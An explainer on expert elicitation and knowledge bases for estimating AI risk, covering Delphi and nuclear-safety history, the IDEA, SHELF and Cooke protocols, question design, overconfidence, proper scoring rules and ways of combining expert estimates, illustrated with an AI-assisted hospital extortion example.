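# Expert elicitation and hand-built knowledge bases for AI risk assessment

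## Why AI risk assessment relies on expert judgement

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for getting estimates of probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. Engineers and regulators use it when there are too few records to calculate these values, and researchers now apply it to harms from artificial intelligence (AI). The answers usually go into a knowledge base, an organised store of facts, categories, causal links or probabilities that people or programs can query. A knowledge base is hand-built when people enter or approve each item individually, rather than having a program extract the items in bulk.

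Suppose a moderately skilled criminal group tries to extort money from a regional hospital by locking its computers, with help from an AI system that can solve security exercises up to a known difficulty. The hospital's insurer would want to know the chance that the hospital pays, as would a regulator deciding what safeguards the AI system needs.

Success rates are hard to estimate from past incidents because the public record mostly contains attacks that did damage, and calculating a rate requires counting the failures too. Twelve known successes would mean a success rate of 60% if there had been twenty attempts, but 3% if there had been four hundred. The record also comes from earlier attackers with earlier tools, and there is no record yet for an AI system released last month.

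Test scores are recent and exact, but they measure what an AI system can do rather than the risk it poses. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat these scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not as its result. If a system solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises, we still don't know how many criminals would use it, whether a targeted hospital keeps working backups, or how closely the exercises resemble a real attack. Touzet and colleagues add that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, probably reflects several abilities at once, so its score is an imprecise measure of any one of them.

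Experiments cannot settle the matter either, because researchers cannot run controlled trials on real adversaries (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). The remaining evidence is fragmentary, and someone has to weigh it. It consists of some incidents, some test results, and some knowledge of how hospitals defend themselves and how criminals choose targets. A regulator who declines to ask experts for a number still has to decide about the safeguards, and the decision will then rest on an estimate that nobody has written down.

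### Probability, baseline and uplift

Touzet and colleagues define AI risk as the likelihood that AI causes or worsens an event, combined with the severity of the outcome. Assessors can often estimate severity from ordinary statistics, such as the cost of closing a hospital for a week, but likelihood is usually harder to estimate.

For an event without a long record, a probability is a degree of belief. An expert who gives an attack a 20% chance of succeeding considers success as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. To be consistent, she must also give the attack an 80% chance of failing. A colleague with different knowledge may give a different probability without either of them having made a mistake.

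Some probability estimates are still better than others. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an expert gives 70% to each of twenty events, about fourteen should happen. If only nine do, she was overconfident. No single event can show this, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time.

Most of the numbers in a risk assessment are conditional probabilities, the chance of one thing given another. Suppose criminals get into the network in 40 of 100 attacks on hospitals, and the hospital pays in 10 of those 40 and in none of the other 60. The chance of payment given entry is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the chance of payment for an attack picked at random is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10%. The chance of entry given payment is 100%. Experts who confuse the chance of payment given entry with the chance of entry given payment can give a sensible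 estimate of the wrong probability.

The baseline is the value of such a number without AI help, and the uplift is the change when AI help is available. In one elicitation that Lorenz and Fritz reproduce, security experts worked from a baseline of 25% for the chance of success at one step in a cyber attack. They then estimated the chance of success with a language model's help, assuming that a particular test exercise was the hardest the model could solve. The experts thus supplied the link from test score to chance of success. If one of them answered 40%, the uplift would be 15 percentage points, or a factor of 1.6. Giving both figures is useful because a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the chance but adds only one percentage point.

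### Surveys, forecasts and latent quantities

People who read that "experts put the risk at 10%" may be reading about any of three different exercises.

An opinion survey measures what a group of people think. If 60% of 500 security professionals agree that AI makes extortion easier, the 60% is the share who hold that opinion, not the chance that a hospital will be extorted. The survey is accurate if the 500 represent their profession, even if the profession is wrong.

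A forecast is about an event that people can later confirm did or did not happen. One example of a forecast question is "Will the police in this country attribute at least one hospital extortion to a group using AI before the end of 2027?", provided that someone has defined in advance what counts as an attribution. When the date arrives, anyone can compare the outcome with the recorded probabilities.

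The hospital question at the head of this section differs from both of these because it asks for a latent quantity, a conditional rate that nobody can observe directly. Lorenz and Fritz describe such a quantity as a rate over a set of assumptions, so changing the attacker's skill, the hospital's defences or the AI system's ability gives a new rate to estimate. They also note that any single outcome is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

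That second point is why only forecasts can be scored directly. Say one expert puts the success rate at 20% and another at 60%, and an attack of the right kind then succeeds. That outcome was three times as probable on the second expert's figure, which is some evidence for the second expert but hardly enough to dismiss the first. Twenty such attacks would probably decide between them, since the first expects about four successes and the second about twelve. But all twenty would have to involve equally skilled criminals, equally defended hospitals and the same AI system, and the defences and AI systems will have changed by the time twenty attacks have taken place.

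The border between the two is not perfectly sharp. Lorenz and Fritz count sea-level rise under a specified emissions scenario as latent, although people will eventually be able to measure the sea level. That measurement will test only the estimates made for the emissions that actually occurred, leaving those for every other scenario untested. Much the same holds for questions about what an AI system would have done without its safeguards.

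Organisers can't test the estimates directly, but they can test the experts by asking seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and checking how well calibrated the replies are. This test is useful only to the extent that the seed questions resemble the latent ones, and for a subject as new as AI-assisted crime, the resemblance may be loose.

### What a knowledge base holds

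An estimate is of little use if nobody can find it again or remember the assumptions behind it. The table shows invented examples of four kinds of entry that a knowledge base for the hospital question might contain.

| Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | Regional hospital: 100 to 500 beds, with its own computer network |
| Recorded incident | Hospital H, March 2025: criminals locked the patient records; the hospital restored them from backups and paid nothing; source, police statement |
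| Causal link | Entry to the network makes payment possible; working backups make it less likely |
| Conditional probability | Chance of payment given entry, without AI help: 25%, plausible range 10% to 45%; source, panel of eight experts |

The category determines which incidents are counted. If the curators widen it to include small clinics, every frequency that depends on it may change. The incident is a documented fact. Causal links can come from engineering, case histories or experts, and the conditional probability in this example comes from an elicitation.

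Elicitation supplies entries, and the knowledge base stores and connects them. In the earlier example, a 40% chance of entry and a 25% chance of payment given entry multiply to 10%. If a later panel judges that AI help raises the chance of entry to 60%, a program can use the causal link between the two entries to update the total to 15%, without anyone having to repeat the question about payment. This assumes that AI help doesn't change the chance of payment given entry. The assumption may well be false, since an AI system might also help with the negotiation, but a reader who sees the two entries side by side can at least spot it and object.

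A risk model is a knowledge base that breaks a harm into steps and computes the total risk from them. The organisation SaferAI uses risk models in its work on cyber attacks. Other knowledge bases classify incidents without computing risk. Older ones include the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which were programs that reasoned from rules taken from specialists.

### Origins at RAND and in nuclear safety

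Expert elicitation and hand-built knowledge bases are both older than the concern with AI. Researchers at RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes its aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts through repeated questionnaires with controlled feedback on the group's opinions. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most cases the answers drew markedly closer together from round to round. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a group can converge on a wrong number, and with a latent quantity no later event will plainly expose the error.

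Nuclear engineers turned to expert judgement because they lacked data for a calculation. In the early 1970s, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show that severe reactor accidents were very unlikely. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by Tom Wellock, historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation, explains that they had to estimate the probability of a core meltdown, an accident that had never happened. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed using fault trees. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. This approach could draw on the statistics that plants did have, such as some on pumps and valves.

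If a cooling system needs only one of its two pumps, and each pump fails independently once in 100 demands, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if both pumps draw on one power supply that fails once in 1,000 demands, the system will fail about 11 times in 10,000. An analyst who overlooks the shared supply will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of eleven, even with good data on the pumps. Analysts need judgement to decide whether the fault tree is missing any branches.

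According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the Commission, was persuaded by Rasmussen's plan but still wondered whether they dared to undertake it. The study took three years and cost $3 million. It was published in 1975 as WASH-1400, and its summary presented very low accident probabilities with far more assurance than the data allowed. A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979.

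About two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. WASH-1400 had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. The NRC's historian credits the accident with saving the study's reputation. The accident supported the study's account of how meltdowns happen, but it could do little to confirm the probabilities, for the same reason that one successful attack on a hospital cannot show whether an estimate of 20% or 60% was right.

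The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five US nuclear plants and made elicitation a formal part of the work. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* traces the new procedure to the criticism of WASH-1400, which lacked a comprehensive analysis of its own uncertainty. According to *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, the project relied mainly on in-house experts and its own staff in the first round, and peer reviewers strongly criticised the result. For the second round, the organisers trained the experts in judging probabilities, helped them break questions into parts, interviewed them individually and documented their answers. Reviewers received this round much better. The NRC issued drafts in 1987 and 1989 and the final report in December 1990.

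Accounts differ on the size of the exercise. Lorenz and Fritz write that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters, each a number or distribution that a risk model needs. Sources closer to the project report far fewer experts. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* reports about 40 experts and roughly 1,000 probability distributions, and the NRC describes seven panels of 3 to 10 members each, with about fifty names in all. The smaller figure is almost certainly right for the panels, which means that each expert had a heavy workload.

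For equipment failures, the analysts used a common database drawn from the operating experience of commercial plants, and replaced its figures with a plant's own where these existed and differed significantly. They sent a question to a panel only if the uncertainty was large, the answer mattered to the total risk and no widely accepted data existed. One panel considered whether molten fuel would melt through the steel shell around the reactor at the Peach Bottom plant, which is a clear example of a latent quantity. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, add that analysts may also ask experts because other sources of information exist but cost too much.

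The same rule for dividing the work would suit AI risk, but experts would do much more of it. Engineers designed a reactor's parts, and operators have logged the failures of those parts for years. Touzet and colleagues stress that AI has little such historical data, and that developers have no complete blueprint of a system's internal logic because training fits its structure to data. The hospital question also involves an attacker who chooses a target and changes methods when they fail. Reactor analysts mostly left such people out, and the NRC lists the omission of sabotage as a limitation of NUREG-1150 and all similar studies.

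## How a structured elicitation is run

A small team would need weeks or months to get a number for the hospital question. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to collect answers to no more than 20 or 30 questions.

Four procedures are in common use and share most of their steps. In the classical Delphi method, the experts never meet. Each one privately writes down an opinion and the reasons for it, a moderator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts may then revise their opinions. The rounds continue until the experts agree or reach a stopping point set in advance, as *Making better decisions in groups* describes. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) also collects private estimates but has only two rounds,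 with a discussion between them.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) begins with private estimates and ends in a meeting where the group agrees on a single probability distribution. In procedures in the style of the mathematician Roger Cooke, each expert gives estimates in confidence to a facilitator, and an analyst combines them by formula, giving more weight to experts who did well on seed questions.

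| Procedure | What experts learn from one another | Where the panel's answer comes from | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous answers and reasons, in writing | A summary of the last round, such as the median | Deference to senior or forceful members |
| IDEA | Anonymous answers, then a discussion of evidence and wording | The average of private second estimates | Misread questions, deference and forced agreement |
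| SHELF | Answers, evidence and possible conflicts of interest, in a meeting | One distribution that the group agrees on | An average that no expert would defend |
| Cooke's style | What the questions mean, but not the others' estimates | A weighted average of private estimates | Group pressure, and too much say for poorly calibrated experts |

### Choosing the experts

The hospital panel needs people who understand criminal groups, hospital networks and AI systems, and few people know all three. An organiser might simply invite the most eminent specialists, but eminence seems to be a poor guide to who estimates well. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested this on the Great Barrier Reef. They asked 76 people to estimate 14 quantities that Australian agencies would measure over the following months, such as the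 density of a coral-eating starfish on one reef. Thirteen of the questions eventually had an answer. (The fourteenth was about stranded turtles, and the method of counting them changed during the study.)

Nothing in the results suggests that reputation would have identified the good estimators. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise had any important correlation with accuracy, and peers had not recommended the most accurate and best calibrated participants. Peers had named 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and the women's 81%. The team compared about ten characteristics, so the difference in calibration could be due to chance.

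Since organisers can't identify the best estimator in advance, Hemming and her co-authors advise them to recruit 10 to 20 people who understand the questions and differ in background and specialism. Recruiting more people adds little. When the reef team pooled the answers of all 58 people who finished the study, the result was no better than that of an average group of five to nine.

Even ten experts can be hard to find. For the panel in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, Barons and Aspinall (2019) sent out 43 invitations, then 67, then 81, and each time only six people could spare the three days. Two of the last six withdrew, and academic colleagues took their places. The security staff needed for an AI-risk panel are probably just as busy, so the panel may be made up of the people who were free rather than those the organisers most wanted.

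### Writing a question with one reading

A question like this invented one spoils an elicitation: "What percentage of attacks on regional hospitals in 2027 will succeed with the help of AI?"

Suppose two experts both expect that 25 of every 100 attacks will involve an AI system and that 10 of those 25 will succeed. The first takes the question to be about the share of AI-assisted attacks that succeed and answers 10 out of 25, or 40%. The second takes it to be about the share of all attacks that are AI-assisted and succeed, and answers 10 out of 100, or 10%. A panel split evenly between the two readings would average 25%, which is wrong on either reading. The organisers would also report wide disagreement among experts who expect the same outcomes.

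A repaired version might run as follows:

> Suppose moderately skilled criminal groups make 100 separate attempts in 2027 to enter the network of a regional hospital with 100 to 500 beds. In every attempt, the group uses an AI system that can solve exercise X but no harder one. In how many attempts will the group gain control of at least one hospital computer within 30 days?

This wording specifies which attacks to count, over what period, with which AI system, and what success means. Experts answer with a count, a format Hemming and colleagues recommend because people are less likely to misunderstand a frequency than a probability.

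The phrase "the hardest it can solve" needs a definition. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) tell their experts that the system solves that task, and easier ones, more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails at harder ones. They also encourage the experts to infer what else such a system could do. That is sensible, because a real attack on a hospital differs from a test exercise, but experts can then imagine different systems.

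Organisers should ask at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, to review the draft. Review doesn't catch everything. The agencies that collect the reef data had checked the 14 reef questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous. Answers to those two varied widely, and the facilitator had to clarify the questions before the second round.

Asking exact questions also means asking many of them. Murray and colleagues aim for about five levels of AI capability for each parameter, so a risk model with six parameters needs about 30 answers from each expert.

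### The briefing pack and practice questions

Before the first round, the experts receive a briefing pack with the project's purpose, timetable, definitions and instructions. It is less clear whether the pack should also include data, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one (anchoring). Hemming and her co-authors therefore advise organisers to hold back past data until the discussion, so that the first estimates rest on each expert's own reasoning and sources.

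Murray and colleagues instead supply base rates, incident reports and similar cases from the start. This seems better for questions about uplift, because if each expert imagines a different baseline, their estimates for the AI-assisted case will differ for reasons unrelated to AI. But an error in the supplied baseline will probably carry over into every answer.

The SaferAI team tested whether an expert would go along with the figures he was given. They sent a cybersecurity specialist twelve baseline probabilities to review, having falsified three of them along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. The test is useful, but it had only one reviewer, and the result depends on how far the false figures were from plausible ones.

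Practice questions teach the experts the format. Unlike seed questions, they can be about tomorrow's weather or next week's share prices, since the answer only has to arrive soon. Practice also reveals clerical mistakes, which are surprisingly common among specialists. Hemming and colleagues list entering the lowest estimate in the box for the best guess, using tonnes instead of kilograms, and giving proportions out of 1 where the form asks for percentages.

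### Private estimates and the four-step question

In the first round, each expert works alone. Under IDEA, panel members may consult any source and talk to anyone outside the panel, but not to one another. They give reasons with their estimates so that the other members can examine them later.

Giving reasons may also help with availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the hospital case, most attacks that come to mind are successful ones. SHELF asks experts to list their evidence before estimating anything. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, wrote questions about different periods, places and groups of patients, partly to remind their experts of everything they knew. They did not test whether this reduced the availability effect. Asking people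 to consider how they might be wrong has better support. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite studies in which considering the alternative reduced overconfidence.

Overconfidence in this setting means giving ranges that are too narrow. When people give a range they are 90% sure of, the truth typically lies inside it only about half the time. The four-step question is a remedy for this. It asks, in order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
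2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give the limits first so that they think about extreme cases before settling on a best guess, which could act as an anchor. Evidence for this order is mixed. In some experiments, stating the best guess first made no difference to how often the ranges contained the truth, and in one experiment it made the ranges contain the truth more often.

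Different experts will choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before anyone can compare them. Suppose an expert answers the repaired hospital question with a lowest value of 10 attempts out of 100, a highest of 45, a best guess of 25 and a confidence of 80%. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/80, or 1.125:

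- Lower limit: 25 − (25 − 10) × 1.125 = 8.1
- Upper limit: 25 + (45 − 25) × 1.125 = 47.5

The calculation assumes that the width of a range grows in proportion to the expert's confidence. Taken literally, this would make her certain that the answer lies between 6.25 and 50, because the multiplier for 100% is 1.25. If her belief followed a bell curve on each side, the multiplier for 90% would be about 1.28, and the range would run from roughly 6 to 51. The method can also produce ranges that include impossible values, such as a negative number of attacks. The analyst cuts such ranges off at zero.

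Hemming and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that it is mainly meant to help experts compare their ranges during the discussion. An expert who dislikes her converted range can change it in the second round. The assumption matters more if an analyst later uses the converted range in a risk model, where the extreme values may account for much of the expected damage.

The four-step question asks experts for their own confidence level, which is then converted to a standard one, because experiments suggest that this reduces overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared it with a three-point version that fixes the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%. In three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts, epidemiologists and public health specialists estimated rates of infectious disease, and ecologists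 and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. In the two studies that compared the formats, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

The reef study found almost the same amount of remaining overconfidence. Before any discussion, the median participant's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time. A reader could reasonably treat an AI-risk panel's 80% range as a 70% range at best, since the reef scientists and epidemiologists were at least estimating things that people regularly measure.

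Two other changes of format have some support. Soll and Klayman, as summarised by Hu and Simmons, slightly reduced overconfidence by asking for the lower and upper limits in separate questions. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer program that asks people to make a series of choices and keeps the range of values those choices have not ruled out. In four experiments comparing it with eight methods that ask for values directly, the program greatly reduced overconfidence and gave more accurate best guesses.

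### Feedback, discussion and second estimates

After the first round, the analyst charts every expert's range for each question, labelled with a code name. The code names guard against deference, the habit of moving towards the answer of whoever seems most senior. The reef results give little reason to expect senior people to be more accurate. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of the research, reports that Delphi led to better group decisions than unconstrained discussion on a variety of tasks. But Delphi also changes other things, such as who can interrupt whom, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from anonymity.

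In an IDEA discussion, the facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The aim is to share evidence and clear up differences of interpretation. The experts don't have to agree, because each then gives a second private estimate.

SHELF asks the experts to agree on a single distribution. They first see one another's distributions and argue about them face to face. Because people with different views may never share a belief, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing all the evidence and hearing the whole discussion. An expert can accept that answer without giving up her own opinion.

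The argument for having experts agree on one distribution is that averaging their separate ones can produce an implausible shape. Williams and colleagues ran an elicitation with three specialists for a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. For one of the probabilities, the equal-weight average had peaks near 0.8 and 1 and a dip around 0.9, and they saw no plausible reason for the dip. But requiring agreement may hide a real division. If half of the hospital panel thinks that criminals will trust AI systems and the other half thinks that they won't, a distribution with two peaks may represent the panel's views accurately.

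### Does discussion improve accuracy?

A panel can converge, as the early Delphi panels did, without becoming more accurate. In the reef study, the true values became known later, so the estimates could be checked for accuracy as well as convergence. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess. Of those, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. The median group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, and they were no wider.

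So the discussion narrowed the spread and also made the ranges modestly more accurate. With 13 questions, the rise from 69% to 77% is one more correct range. When a group's average best guess changed, it moved towards the truth only about half the time (a median of 52% of changes). Hemming and colleagues also had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussing them, so some of the gain may have come from simply taking a second look.

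Averaging individual estimates reduced error more than discussion did. On the study's error score, where lower is better, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round, before any discussion, and the median group scored 0.032. After discussion, the median group scored 0.027.

The largest individual gains came mostly from people who had misunderstood a question. In one group, all but one of the experts put the density of starfish at 0.5 or lower, but the outlier pulled the group's average up to 10.16. After the discussion, the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. In the comments on that question, one participant withdrew an answer of 60 and replaced it with 0.6.

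Something similar seems to have happened in the motor neurone disease study. Williams and colleagues had their three specialists answer ten questions with known answers, first alone and later as a SHELF group. The group's distributions were narrower than the averages, and they scored better than both an equal-weight average and Cooke's method on two of three measures and second best on the third. One expert's private answers had been far from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people instead of a percentage, and the meeting brought them closer together. The result is encouraging for SHELF, but it isn't enough to rank the methods, because the study had only three experts and ten questions and the private answers were already available to the group when it met.

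The most direct evidence that discussion helps comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that began in 2011, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Hemming and colleagues cite results from it in which adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process made the answers more accurate. Discussion may help more with questions about AI risk, which are long and hypothetical and so probably easier to misread than questions about elections or starfish. But nobody can check this directly when the quantities are latent.

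### Aggregation and the published record

In most applications of IDEA, the analyst converts the experts' second-round ranges to a common confidence level, then takes separate plain averages of the lowest values, best guesses and highest values. If three experts give best guesses of 20, 25 and 60 attempts out of 100, the panel's best guess is 35. A single outlier can shift a small panel's average a long way, as the starfish example shows. The analyst should ask that expert for reasons during the discussion, and remove the answer only if it is plainly impossible. Park and Budescu reanalysed data from two earlier studies and found that pooled ranges were less overconfident than individual ones. Researchers still dispute whether a plain average is the best formula.

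Some experts will drop out between rounds. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 did, mostly because they had too much other work. Keeping their first-round answers made the group results slightly worse, so the team left those answers out.

The experts then review and sign off the final figures, and the organisers publish the record. The record should contain the exact questions, the briefing pack, the rule for converting ranges, the number of people who dropped out, and each expert's second estimate under a code name next to the panel's average. The reef team also released both rounds of estimates and the computer code for the analysis. An AI-risk panel should add the date and its definition of the AI system, so that a reader two years later knows which systems the experts had in mind. It should also record the experts' reasons. If a panel put the hospital figure at 35 because its members expected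 most hospitals to lack working backups, a later survey of hospital backups can show whether the figure needs revising.

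## How experts' calibration is scored and their answers combined

When three experts answer 20, 25 and 60 attempts out of 100, a plain average weights their answers equally. That is reasonable if the organisers know nothing about how well each expert estimates. If they have seen each expert's answers to questions with known results, they can try to do better. They then need one rule to score each expert's record and another to combine the panel's answers into one.

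### Scores for yes-or-no forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.7² = 0.49 if it happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and scores nearer to zero are better. The same forecaster scores ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the event happens and ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it doesn't.

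Under both scores, a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. Say she believes the probability is p and reports q. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p. Her expected logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at p and negative above it, so she also does best on this score by reporting honestly.

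Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Some natural alternatives are not proper. If organisers used the absolute difference between the reported probability, q, and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), with lower scores being better, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect a score of 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q, so she would do best by reporting zero.

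The choice between the two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, matters for rare events. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1% probability, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.9801 and 0.9998, though the first expert thought the disaster a hundred times as likely. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, and an expert who had said zero would score minus infinity. If the disaster doesn't happen, the two experts' scores are nearly equal under either method.

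An expert's total Brier score can also hide poor calibration. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the example of an expert who knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a 50% probability on every toss. After 100 tosses her total is 25 whether the coin came up heads 50 times or 100 times, so organisers can't tell from the total alone that 50% was badly wrong in the second case. A rival who noticed the run of heads would still beat her, so comparing experts' scores does reward skill.

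### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method, usually called the classical model, scores the whole set of answers together and applies to quantities instead of events. For each seed question, the expert gives three values, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. These values (quantiles) divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, true values should fall into the intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

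The analyst counts where the true values fell on N seed questions and writes the observed shares as s. The mismatch between s and p is

I = Σ s ln(s/p)

where an empty interval adds nothing. I is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares move away from p. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, 2NI follows approximately a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such mismatches get by chance. The calibration score is the area of that curve above the observed 2NI. In other words, it is the probability that a calibrated expert would match p at least this badly through bad luck.

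Here are two invented experts who have answered the same ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | I | 2NI | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.075 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

For Anna, the sum is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.069 − 0.047 + 0.053 = 0.075. Ben's 90% ranges missed the truth six times when they should have missed about once, so he is very overconfident.

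Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the method adds an information score. Calleo (2026) sets out the standard procedure in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the true value and every expert's values, then extends it by 10% at each end to get the background range. An expert's information score is Σ p ln(p/r), summed over the expert's four intervals and averaged over the questions, where p is the probability assigned to an interval and r is the share of the background range it covers.

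Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100 and Anna's three values are 10, 25 and 45. Her intervals cover 10%, 15%, 20% and 55% of the range, which gives an information score of 0.70. Ben's values of 20, 25 and 30 give a score of 1.78. Anna's 90% range is 3.5 times as wide as Ben's, and his score is about 2.5 times as high as hers.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. If Anna and Ben are typically as informative as in this example, the products are about 0.48 for her and 0.003 for him. Without a cut-off, she gets 99.3% of the weight and he gets 0.7%. Ben gets almost no weight because Anna's calibration score is nearly 400 times his, and no plausible gain in informativeness could make up for that.

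To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the pooled answer on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product. Any cut-off between 0.002 and 0.68 removes Ben. A common variant calculates the information score separately for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question gets less weight on it.

Colson and Cooke report that, with a cut-off, the combined score is proper in the long run, meaning that over many questions honest answers give the best expected result. This does not hold for only ten questions, where an expert who cared only about her calibration score could get 0.83, the highest possible, without knowing much. She would give two ranges that she knew to be absurd, one too high and one too low, and eight enormous ones with the midpoint deliberately set too low in half of them.

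### What ten seed questions can prove

Ten questions are enough to detect calibration as poor as Ben's, because a calibrated expert would miss six or more of them only about once in 7,000 such tests.

Smaller faults are much harder to detect. A mildly overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time has a 38% chance of missing at most once in ten questions, and so appearing well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 26% chance of missing two or more. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

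The scores of good experts are also unstable. If one true value had fallen below Anna's range instead of in her upper middle interval, her score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.30. This is partly because the score is a tail probability, which for a calibrated expert is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if there are enough independent questions. One in three pairs of perfectly calibrated experts will have scores that differ by a factor of three or more. The classical model would give one expert in such a pair at least three times the weight of an equally informative colleague because of luck.

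Many real panels contain a few experts who pass and several who fail as badly as Ben. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report on 530 experts in 49 studies. About three quarters had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Seed questions can therefore be useful for finding the worst estimators, even if they are little help in ranking the best.

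### Ways to combine the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of a catastrophic event at 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The table compares four rules for combining these estimates and shows how changing the lowest one affects the results. The performance weights, made up for this example, are 90% for the expert who said 2% and 10% for the expert who said 10%.

| Rule | Lowest answer 0.01% | Lowest answer 1% | Lowest answer 0 |
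|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities, equal weights | 9.4% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Average of probabilities, performance weights | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average of log-odds, equal weights | 2.1% | 5.2% | 0 |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The analyst averages the five log-odds and converts the average back to a probability. An answer of 0.01% has log-odds of −9.2, compared with −2.2 for 10%, so one very confident expert can change the result a lot. An answer of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so it makes the combined probability zero even if the other four answers are high.

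The average of probabilities barely changes if an expert says 0.01% instead of 1%. Almost two thirds of its 9.4% comes from the one expert who said 30%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Performance weighting largely reproduces the answer of whoever did well on the seed questions. Swapping the 90% and 10% weights in this example would raise the result from 2.8% to 9.2%.

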